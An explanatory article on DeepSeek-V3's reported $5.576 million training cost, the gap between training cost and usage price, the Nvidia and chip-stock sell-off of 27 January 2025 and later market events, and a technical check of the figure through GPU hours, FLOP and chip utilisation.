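# DeepSeek's reported training cost and the market fall of January 2025

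## What is DeepSeek, and what does it cost to train an AI model?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and releases them for anyone to download. In December 2024 it reported that the final training of its model DeepSeek-V3 had cost $5.576 million in rented chip time. A month later it released another model, DeepSeek-R1. Many investors and journalists then read the $5.576 million figure as a breakthrough in efficiency, and the chip designer Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value in one day. Much of the confusion arose because people used both "DeepSeek" and "cost" to mean several different things.

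### The company and its two models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He already ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* ranked it among the top four Chinese funds of its type. According to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the fund spent about 200 million yuan on a first cluster of 1,100 chips, and two years later 1 billion yuan on a second with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. It bought the A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that acquaintances saw the chip buying as an odd hobby, and that a business partner did not take Liang seriously when he described a 10,000-chip cluster.

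High-Flyer paid for everything DeepSeek did until June 2026. That month the company took its first outside money in a round of roughly 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). By November 2026 a second round had valued it at about $91.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. But when DeepSeek published the headline figure, it had one private backer and did not have to explain its spending to outside investors.

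DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a general model that answers more or less directly, while R1 is a reasoning model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before giving an answer. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, an intermediate product of V3's training.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *DeepSeek-R1* that this extra training made a large difference on some tests and a small one on others. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 79.8%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, V3 scored 88.5 and R1 90.8. So V3 already had most of the knowledge, and R1 added skill at working through problems. In a later version of the paper, Guo and colleagues put the cost of the extra training at $294,000.

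The headline figure of $5.6 million is for V3 and excludes the work that turned V3's base model into R1. Adding R1's training brings the total to about $5.9 million, so anyone who said in January 2025 that R1 had cost $5.6 million had the wrong model but was only slightly off on the cost.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

Nearly all of V3's training was pre-training. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. The training program feeds the network text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next in the text more probable. DeepSeek did this with 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but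 does not reliably answer questions.

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure on a far smaller collection of example questions with good answers. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 of these examples for R1. Fine-tuning makes the model respond like an assistant and gives it the skills the examples demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a written answer for the model to copy. The model generates several attempts at a question, something scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek drew 16 attempts for each question. In mathematics, a right final answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for correct formatting that the example below ignores. DeepSeek then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard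 deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. When DeepSeek applied this method directly to V3's base model, the score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all sixteen attempts fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore works much better on a base model that is already good, as Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, pointed out about R1. The $294,000 was enough because DeepSeek had already spent several million dollars on V3.

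### How to measure the work

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, called the active parameters, for each token. This design is called mixture of experts. In most layers, a routing step picks eight of 256 small sub-networks, or "experts", for each token, and one more expert handles every token. The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic the training takes.

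The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For V3 that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A network that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 18 times as much for the same text.

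Companies pay for chips by time, so working out the cost means converting FLOP into GPU hours. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU hour is one GPU used for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. No chip runs at its peak speed throughout a training run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI estimated V3's utilisation at around 23%, taking the H800's peak as 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the coarse 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used in much of the calculation. That is not especially high, but mixture-of-experts models such as V3 are awkward to train because the experts sit on different chips and the data for each token has to travel between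 them.

Put together, the chip cost of a training run is

FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a GPU hour,

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. A company can lower the result in several ways that have little to do with each other. It can find a method that needs fewer FLOP, keep its chips busier, buy faster chips, or rent at a better price. Someone who sees only the dollar total has no means of knowing which of these happened.

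### What counts as the cost

The formula covers the final training run, the one run that produces the released model. A good deal of spending lies outside it.

Developers also use computing power before the final run, for experiments, failed runs, small test models and data preparation. DeepSeek's researchers tested their methods for R1 on a model with 30 billion parameters before training the full-size one, and the $294,000 does not include those tests. Someone also has to own the chips and the servers, cables, buildings and power supply around them. Researchers draw salaries, and data can cost money to buy or clean. After release, the cost of running the model grows with every question users ask and can go on for years.

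*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares treating the headline figure as V3's full cost to picking one line from a product's bill of materials and calling it the price of the whole product. The comparison is fair, but it leaves open which total to use instead, and there is no single right one.

Suppose the company owns 10,000 chips that cost $40,000 each, including servers and buildings. It uses 2,000 of them for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to train the model it releases. In the year before, its researchers used another 18 million GPU hours on experiments. Chips like these rent for $2 an hour. Staff and data for the project cost $40 million.

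| What the company counts | Cost of "the model" |
|---|---|
| The final training run: 2 million GPU hours at $2 | $4 million |
| The same, plus research compute: 20 million GPU hours at $2 | $40 million |
| The same, plus staff and data | $80 million |
| The purchase of the 10,000 chips and their buildings | $400 million |

The largest figure is a hundred times the smallest, and the company could truthfully publish any of them. A rival that already knew the recipe and could rent chips would need about $4 million to repeat the run. One that had to work out the recipe for itself would need nearer $80 million. The $400 million is the price of buying the cluster. Adding it to the other figures would count the chips twice, because the rental price already covers them. The chips also outlast the model, so if the company trains ten models of the same size on them in all, it could reasonably assign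 a tenth of the purchase price, $40 million, to each.

In May 2023, a year and a half before V3, 暗涌Waves reported that it cost about 50 million yuan to get started with large models and about 10 million to train one once. The same article put the cost of High-Flyer's second cluster at 1 billion yuan, about a hundred times the cost of a single training run.

### Training cost and usage price

DeepSeek's models were also cheap to use, which is separate from what they cost to train. Developers who use a model through its owner's servers pay per million tokens, at one rate for the text they send and a higher rate for the text they receive. A company can set these prices far above the cost of running the model, or below it for a while, but they must eventually cover that cost.

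On the day it released V3, DeepSeek (2024) announced that from 8 February it would charge $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. Until then, customers would pay the same rates as for its older model, V2, which Epoch AI put at about $0.30 per million output tokens. V3's output price was therefore due to rise almost fourfold, even though the cost of training it was already fixed.

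The comparison between R1 and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, drew the most attention. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on par with o1 and priced it at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. VentureBeat reported these prices correctly, but its headline promised 95% less "cost", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean the cost of making the model.

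A more efficient model probably explains little of the price gap. Epoch AI attributed most of it to OpenAI's large profit margins and DeepSeek's very thin ones, though it said R1 might also need less reasoning per answer. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They noted that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1 at an even lower price, without the same excitement. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's low prices had already set off a price war in China. DeepSeek's prices also don't seem to track its costs closely, since it charged twice as much for R1's output as for V3's, even though the two models have the same architecture and number of active parameters. R1's longer texts do take somewhat more arithmetic per token, but a price list doesn't show how much of the doubling this explains.

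Many later accounts confused the low cost of training DeepSeek's model with the low price of using it. The mistake was easy to make because the two were sometimes reported together. On 26 December 2024, for example, the software developer Simon Willison distinguished between them in a blog post, but listed the training cost of under $6 million a few lines above the new usage prices.

### Why falling training costs attract attention

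Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, due to better methods. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), so cheaper chips, lower rents and higher utilisation reduce the cost of training but don't count as algorithmic progress. Mixture of experts counts to the extent that a model with fewer active parameters performs as well as a conventional model that takes more arithmetic to train.

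Patel and colleagues cited estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of about 4 each year. They also cited a higher estimate, a factor of 10, from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. At the lower rate, matching a model that takes 100 units of compute today would take 25 units in a year and about 6 in two years. At the higher rate, it would take 1 unit in two years. Companies have mostly put the savings into more capable models, and their total spending has gone up.

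People who worry about a sudden acceleration of AI watch training costs because better methods can spread much faster than hardware. A new chip factory takes years to build, while a better training method can multiply what existing chips can do as soon as somebody writes the code. If AI systems do much of the research that finds such methods, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress might speed up sharply without new factories. A model that is unusually cheap to train could be an early sign of that, and it would also mean that many more companies and governments could afford to train one.

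But the cost of training a model to a given level of capability also falls in ordinary years. A model that needs a sixteenth of the compute of an equally capable model from two years earlier is on trend if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 4 each year, and well behind the trend if they cut it by a factor of 10. A cheap model is a sign of acceleration only if it beats the trend, and whether it does depends on what its reported cost includes and which older model it is compared with.

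## What happened to share prices on 27 January 2025 and afterwards?

DeepSeek published the headline figure in V3's technical report in the last week of December 2024, so investors had a month to make that comparison before the sell-off on Monday 27 January 2025. That day was Nvidia's worst in percentage terms since March 2020, according to Fox Business' *China's DeepSeek derails Nasdaq, Nvidia, AI darlings*, which means no fall that large had followed the V3 report.

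### From the V3 report to the sell-off

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, when US stock exchanges were closed for a public holiday. After they reopened, much of that week's news pointed to more spending on AI. President Trump announced a $500 billion venture, led by SoftBank and OpenAI, to build AI infrastructure in the United States, as AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) reported. Meta raised its planned capital spending for 2025 to as much as $65 billion.

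US Google searches for DeepSeek's name jumped on the day of R1's release and climbed until 28 January (Zhao 2025, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*). On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. DeepSeek had not yet published its $294,000 figure for R1's training cost, so the figure circulating that weekend was still the one from December. On Monday 27 January, AFP described it as what DeepSeek had spent "developing its model".

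The selling started in Asia. In Tokyo, SoftBank and the chip-testing company Advantest each lost more than 8%. Chinese companies with links to DeepSeek rose, and Fortune reported that one of them, Merit Interactive, gained the maximum its exchange allows in a day. European makers of chip-manufacturing equipment fell next. Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* reported closing losses of 7% for ASML, 11% for BE Semiconductor and 12% for ASM International.

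New York had the largest losses. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from about $142 to about $118.50. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, lost 3.1%, and the broader S&P 500 lost 1.5%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which covers the main chip companies, dropped 9.2%, its sharpest fall since March 2020, according to Intuition's *DeepSeek's market shock*.

### How much Nvidia lost

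Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* gave the most precise of the common figures for the loss. Other reports gave $593 billion, and many rounded to $590 billion or $600 billion. The differences don't matter much, because market value is the share price times the number of shares, and Nvidia had roughly 24.5 billion shares. A difference of 16 cents in the price, or 0.7% in the share count, would turn $589 billion into $593 billion. Lower figures, such as AFP's "more than $500 billion", date from the middle of the trading day.

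On any of these counts, it was the largest one-day loss of market value by any company up to then. Nvidia had set the previous record, $279 billion, in September 2024. The new record reflected Nvidia's size as much as the news. A 17% fall had cost it far less in earlier years, and very few companies have ever been worth $590 billion. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion on the Friday and about $2.9 trillion on the Monday evening.

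### Who lost and who did not

The closing prices vary a good deal by type of company. The figures below come from *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025), published by Intuition, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank.

| Company | Main link to AI | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Chips for data centres | −19% |
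| Nvidia | AI chips | −17% |
| Broadcom | AI and networking chips | −17% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −11% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28% |
| GE Vernova | Power-station equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | Nuclear electricity | −20.8% |
| Alphabet | AI models, cloud computing | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, stake in OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, stake in Anthropic | +0.2% |
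| Meta | AI models, large buyer of chips | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers, little AI spending | +3.3% |

The heavy losses fell on companies that sell chips, electricity and generating equipment, while the owners and backers of American AI developers lost a few per cent or gained. That fits a fear that AI developers would need much less computing power than investors had assumed. In a comment reprinted by Tom's Hardware, Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, said there could be less demand for chips, power and large data centres. If investors had mainly feared that a Chinese company would take customers from American AI developers, the owners and backers of those developers should have lost the most.

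Two details support this reading. The electricity companies that fell most were those whose shares had risen on hopes of selling power to data centres, while the more ordinary utilities Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power ended the day higher. Meta, which had said days earlier that it would spend more on AI, also rose, which makes sense if investors thought it would now get more for its money.

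Share prices are weaker evidence of how the developers themselves fared, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares and a stake in either was a small part of Microsoft's or Amazon's value. The size of the falls also depended on earlier gains, since shares that have risen fast on one idea tend to fall quickly when people start to doubt it. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, noted that Vistra and Constellation had been the second- and tenth-best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024.

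### What the event studies found

An event study tries to separate an event's effect on share prices from the effect of everything else that moved the market. The researcher uses each share's past relation to the market to predict the return it would have had without the event, then subtracts this from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If a share usually moves twice as much as the market and the market falls 1.5%, its predicted return is −3%. If the share actually falls 17%, its abnormal return is −14%.

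Zhao, at Singapore Management University, applied the method to 3,474 US companies from 21 to 28 January. Zhao wanted to know whether companies that might use AI had gained, so he or she left AI developers and their hardware suppliers out of the main sample. A company counted as exposed to generative AI if anyone had mentioned the subject on its calls with investors in 2023 or 2024, and 733 companies met this test. The predictions allowed for movements in the whole market and for the usual differences between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

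Over the six trading days, the exposed companies did about 1.2 percentage points better than the others. Zhao estimated that this gap was worth $200.4 billion of market value, about a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. The AI developers and hardware suppliers, which Zhao examined separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

The 1.2% is a difference between two groups, and it depends on how well a mention of AI on a call measures a company's prospects with AI. Zhao checked for false positives by replacing the AI keywords with words about tariffs and, separately, by moving the window to the six trading days before R1's release. Neither check produced a significant effect. The gains didn't reverse over the following month, as they might have if they reflected only investors' excitement. The draft is preliminary, but its result agrees with the table above: investors marked down sellers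 of AI inputs and marked up some likely users.

Two smaller studies had similar results. *DeepSeek R1's Breakthrough Impact on Semiconductor Markets* found a significant negative reaction among US chip companies. *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (2025) found a significant positive reaction among 152 companies in China's AI industry.

Taboga was more cautious and reported the price changes without estimating how much of them R1 caused. It was earnings season, and Trump had threatened Colombia with tariffs on Sunday 26 January, but neither easily explains why Vistra lost more than a quarter of its value on the same day that Duke Energy rose. It's uncertain how much of the total fall DeepSeek caused, but it's hard to find another explanation for which shares fell and which rose.

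A fall like this is also unusual for the release of an AI model. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, identified companies whose shares tend to rise when people use more AI. Around model releases by the leading developers, those companies' shares outperformed those of the companies least exposed to AI use by 1.7% over five days.

### The recovery

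Some analysts expected a rebound at once. Morningstar kept its fair value estimate for Nvidia at $130 a share, so the share price went from about 9% above the estimate to about 9% below it in one day. Morningstar analyst Brian Colello doubted that the big cloud companies would pause their plans, because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. Much of that money came from cloud companies and AI developers, whose capital spending investors had expected to shrink. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, over 40% more than its value on the Friday before the sell-off.

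Use of AI grew much faster than Nvidia's sales. Taboga took figures from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter handled about 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 64% to 23%, but their weekly total rose almost fortyfold, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens. These figures overstate the market's growth if OpenRouter was gaining customers, and Borri and colleagues estimated that it carries only about 2% of the world's AI use. Even so, they make it hard to argue that cheap Chinese models shrank the American developers' business.

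The wider market recovered too. The S&P 500 was at about 5,996 around midday on 27 January 2025. By 19 October 2026 it was at about 7,701, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026), which is 28% higher. By June 2026 chip shares had gone through what Capelouto (2026), in *Chip stocks fall after extended rally*, called a historic rally.

### Kimi K3 and the sell-off of July 2026

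The closest parallel came eighteen months after R1. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored close to the best American models. Reporters immediately compared it with DeepSeek. In the Associated Press article *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping*, Choe (2026) reported that on 17 July stock indexes fell 6.5% in Taipei and 4% in Tokyo, and the chip manufacturer TSMC lost 7.3%. Nvidia lost 2.2%, and Apple briefly overtook it as the most valuable company on Wall Street, but Nvidia regained the lead by the close.

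Taboga compared the two episodes, using price changes over one trading day for R1 and two for Kimi K3. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% both times, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 3.0% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026. But Nvidia, which fell 17% in January 2025, fell only 4.6% in July 2026. The worst losses in July 2026 were at two other Chinese AI developers, Zhipu AI (−35.1%) and MiniMax (−17.1%).

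The difference makes sense given what each company had announced. Moonshot did not claim that its training was unusually cheap. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of OpenAI's best model and about seven times R1's output price at launch. Taboga concluded that investors had treated R1 as news about the cost of making AI, but Kimi K3 as news of another strong competitor. Kimi K3 competed most directly with Zhipu AI and MiniMax.

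Even the 4.6% probably overstates the effect of Kimi K3 on Nvidia, because chip shares were already falling. They had lost 12% in two trading days at the start of July, while the Dow Jones index of large American companies reached a record (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). On 16 July itself, Alphabet lost nearly 4.5% after reports that it had delayed its next model, and this triggered a wider retreat from technology shares, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026). Oil prices were also rising because of the war between the United States and Iran. By the close on 17 July the chip index was 20% below its recent peak, but Kimi K3 had been out for only the last two days of that decline.

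Within days the Chinese developer Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough chips to serve them. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 5.4% on the following Monday, which *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) attributed to expectations that competition between developers would increase spending on hardware. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a widely used index of model performance.

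### Larger falls without a cheap model

Chip shares remained volatile through the autumn. In October 2026 the Philadelphia index fell for eight trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since October 2008, and lost 15.7% in all. Reuters pointed to worries about higher interest rates and about how companies would pay for AI infrastructure.

The index fell 12.25% on 5 November, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). This was more than the 9.2% it lost on 27 January 2025, and it had nothing to do with a cheap model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026) reported that investors were wondering whether newly elected officials would restrict data centre construction. By 3 December the index had recovered enough to pass 10,000. Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026)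 reported that it lost 6.4% the next day.

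## How was the $5.6 million figure calculated, and is it credible?

The $5.6 million figure that alarmed investors in January 2025 comes from a table in DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek added up the GPU hours for three stages of training and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The last column below, which is not in DeepSeek's table, shows the GPU hours divided by the 2,048 chips in the cluster.

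| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 57 days |

Context extension is extra training on longer texts, which DeepSeek used to raise the length V3 can handle from the 4,096 tokens of the main pre-training to about 128,000. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned the base model into a usable assistant. Pre-training accounts for 96% of the total, so the headline figure is credible if the pre-training hours and the price are credible.

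DeepSeek openly stated that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3 ..." and experiments. The excluded costs may be large, but they don't affect whether DeepSeek told the truth about the final training run.

### The price of a GPU hour

The $5.576 million figure is what the training run would have cost a company that rented the same chips at $2 an hour each. DeepSeek didn't pay anyone that amount because, according to Patel and colleagues, it mostly runs its own data centres. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

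A rough outside estimate suggests that $2 an hour was fair. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour, most of it the purchase price spread over the chip's life. Press thought full operating costs might add 50% to 100%. That gives $1.71 to $2.28 an hour, which would put V3's training at $4.8 million to $6.4 million.

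### Where the hours come from

DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster. Multiplying 180,000 by the 14.8 trillion tokens used gives exactly the 2,664,000 GPU hours it reported for pre-training. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the total from the cluster's speed and the number of tokens, rather than adding up hours from the cluster's records.

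A total calculated this way leaves out time lost to breakdowns. DeepSeek said training never went wrong in a way that forced it to return to an earlier saved version of the model. But *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, described crashed servers and failed chips as a frequent cause of costly restarts in long training runs. If the cluster had stood idle for a tenth of the time, the true cost of pre-training would have been about $0.6 million higher.

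The same paper allows a check on the training speed. To compare two ways of wiring the cluster's network, Zhao and colleagues measured how fast 2,048 H800s trained V3 and got 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54.25 days, or 2,667,000 GPU hours, about 0.1% more than DeepSeek had reported five months earlier.

The time per training step gives the same daily total. Each step, meaning one adjustment of the parameters, took 19.926 seconds, which allows 4,336 steps a day. For most of the run, according to the V3 report, each step covered 15,360 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 62.9 million tokens, so a day's steps covered 272.8 billion tokens.

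Both documents come from DeepSeek, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But if DeepSeek had made up its GPU hours, it would have had to keep the false figures consistent to three or four digits in a later paper about network hardware.

### How fast the chips ran

The reported GPU hours also have to be enough for the arithmetic, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. By the 6-FLOP rule of thumb, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2,664,000 GPU hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, that averages about 343 trillion operations a second per chip.

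Epoch AI divided this speed by a peak of 1,500 trillion operations a second to get its utilisation of about 23%. That peak rests on two assumptions. One is the version of the chip. Nvidia sold the H800 as a plug-in card (PCIe) and as a faster module that sits directly on the server's board (SXM), and Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the cards. The other is the use of the peak for 8-bit numbers, which is twice the peak for 16-bit ones. The utilisation changes a good deal with either assumption:

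| Chip version | Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 8-bit | 1,500 | 23% |
| PCIe | 16-bit | 750 | 46% |
| SXM | 8-bit | 1,979 | 17% |
| SXM | 16-bit | 989 | 35% |

On the first point, Zhao and colleagues established that DeepSeek used the SXM version. The second point has no single right answer, because DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for only part of V3's arithmetic.

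Zhao and colleagues used the 16-bit peak and reported a utilisation of 38.94%. This is higher than the 35% in the table because they counted more arithmetic, about 250 billion FLOP per token instead of the 222 billion given by the rule of thumb. The rule leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the ones before it. With attention included, V3's pre-training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by the reported hours gives 386 trillion operations a second per chip, close to the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured. They also reported a utilisation of 43.73%, which includes comparisons with later tokens that the model does not use.

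So 17%, 23%, 39% and 44% can all describe the same run at the same speed. Comparing V3's utilisation with another model's makes sense only if both figures use the same convention.

The reported hours are physically possible under any of these conventions. If every chip had run constantly at its full 8-bit peak, the job would have taken about 520,000 GPU hours and cost about $1 million, and DeepSeek reported about five times those figures.

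The calculation also makes it unlikely that DeepSeek understated the hours it used. If it had needed twice the reported hours for the same 14.8 trillion tokens, its utilisation would have been about 19% of the 16-bit peak, half of what its engineers reported, even though they had published much of the software that made the run efficient. Epoch AI found it harder to explain why the run had cost so much than why it had cost so little, given how far below the 8-bit peak the chips ran.

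### Why the chips did not run faster

Epoch AI's answer was the traffic between the chips that hold V3's experts. V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and in each of them a token goes to eight experts chosen by the routing step. At that point the network represents the token as 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each. Sending every token to its experts once in every layer means moving

2 bytes × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes.

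In the worst case, all of this data would pass over the links between servers, which carry about 50 gigabytes a second for each chip. Sending it to the experts would take 11 days and 7 hours with 2,048 chips. The experts' results also have to come back, and a similar exchange happens when the program works out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI calculated that communication alone could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run.

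DeepSeek designed V3 around this problem. Each server holds eight chips, and Zhao and colleagues put the practical speed of the links inside a server at about 160 gigabytes a second, four times that of the links between servers. DeepSeek therefore limited the routing so that the eight experts for any token sit on at most four servers. A chip sends one copy of the token to each of those servers, and the faster internal links carry it to the experts. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing copies as 8-bit numbers, which halved their size. Sending half as many copies at half the size would cut the time for the outward transfer in Epoch AI's calculation from about 11 days to about 3.

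Most of the remaining traffic could take place while the chips were calculating, because DeepSeek scheduled the data for some tokens to travel while the chips processed others. But up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled communication and were not available for training arithmetic. The chips were also idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each step, because each group of chips held only some of the network's layers and had to wait for results from the others.

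To comply with US export rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links inside a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second for the H800, the export version of the H100. Patel and colleagues noted that the two chips have the same computing power, so a company with H100s might have needed somewhat fewer hours for the same run.

### An estimate from general formulas

Press estimated V3's cost differently, using general formulas that calculate how much arithmetic a language model requires from its number of layers, the size of its internal vectors and the length of the texts. For V3, the formulas gave 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.5 million GPU hours and $2.9 million. The hours are close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million, and the dollar figure is lower mostly because Press used a lower price for a GPU hour. Press concluded that V3 fits the known relation between a model's size and its training cost.

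The close match in hours is partly luck, because two of Press's choices nearly cancel out. Press counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of the usual two, which halved the result. Press also assumed that most of the training used texts of 32,000 tokens, when DeepSeek used 4,096, and this raised the result by about 60%.

With both corrected, the formulas give about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the total implied by DeepSeek's own count per token. The run would take 3.4 million GPU hours at the 300 trillion operations a second that Press assumed for a typical chip, or 2.6 million at the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured. The formulas confirm the amount of arithmetic, but someone who doubts that DeepSeek's chips ran as fast as it reported could still argue for a cost about a quarter higher.

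### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek released V3's weights, the final values of all its parameters, so anyone can count the parameters. *An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture*, a technical post, gives the total as 671,026,419,200, of which 36,625,618,432 are active for each token. The count excludes a small module that DeepSeek used during training to predict more than one token ahead. The number of active parameters in the FLOP calculation is therefore known to within about 1%.

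Outsiders can also check whether a cluster of 2,048 chips was large enough. Training takes far more memory than running a model, because the program has to store intermediate results and several extra numbers for each parameter. *Memory*, from the same series, puts the total for V3 at more than 100 times what one chip can hold. It then applies DeepSeek's published methods for dividing the model among chips and storing some numbers less precisely, and finds that each chip's share fits into its 80 gigabytes with about 18 to spare. The calculation relies on assumptions about a few details that DeepSeek didn't publish, but it removes one possible reason to think DeepSeek must have used a larger cluster.

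A company with the right chips can now also test whether the speed of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens is realistic by timing the same model. According to the introduction to the series, *DeepSeek-V3*, the industry's MLPerf speed tests have included pre-training with V3's design since version 6.0.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the number of tokens. A model's weights don't record how much text it was trained on, and the utilisation test doesn't help, because it depends only on the ratio of tokens to hours. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens in 5.3 million GPU hours and then halved both numbers in its report, every calculation above would come out the same, but the true cost would have been about $11 million. The release dates don't rule this out either, because pre-training would have taken about 108 days on the same cluster and V3 came out seven months after V2.

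The evidence on this point is circumstantial. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of V3's size. Press pointed out that a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter gives 13.4 trillion for V3's 671 billion parameters. This is weak support because the rule comes from conventional models, which use all their parameters for every token. The rule would give less than a trillion tokens if applied only to the parameters V3 uses for each token.

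Some people doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good for the amount of compute DeepSeek reported. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and scored well below V3, and an understated compute figure for V3 would explain part of that gap. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. It thought better methods were enough to explain the gap, because Llama 3 70B lacks many of V3's design improvements. Patel and colleagues objected to how much the figure leaves out, but they also accepted it as the chip cost of the pre-training run.

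### The cost of R1

DeepSeek broke down its $294,000 for R1 in September 2025, in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, again at $2 a GPU hour:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |
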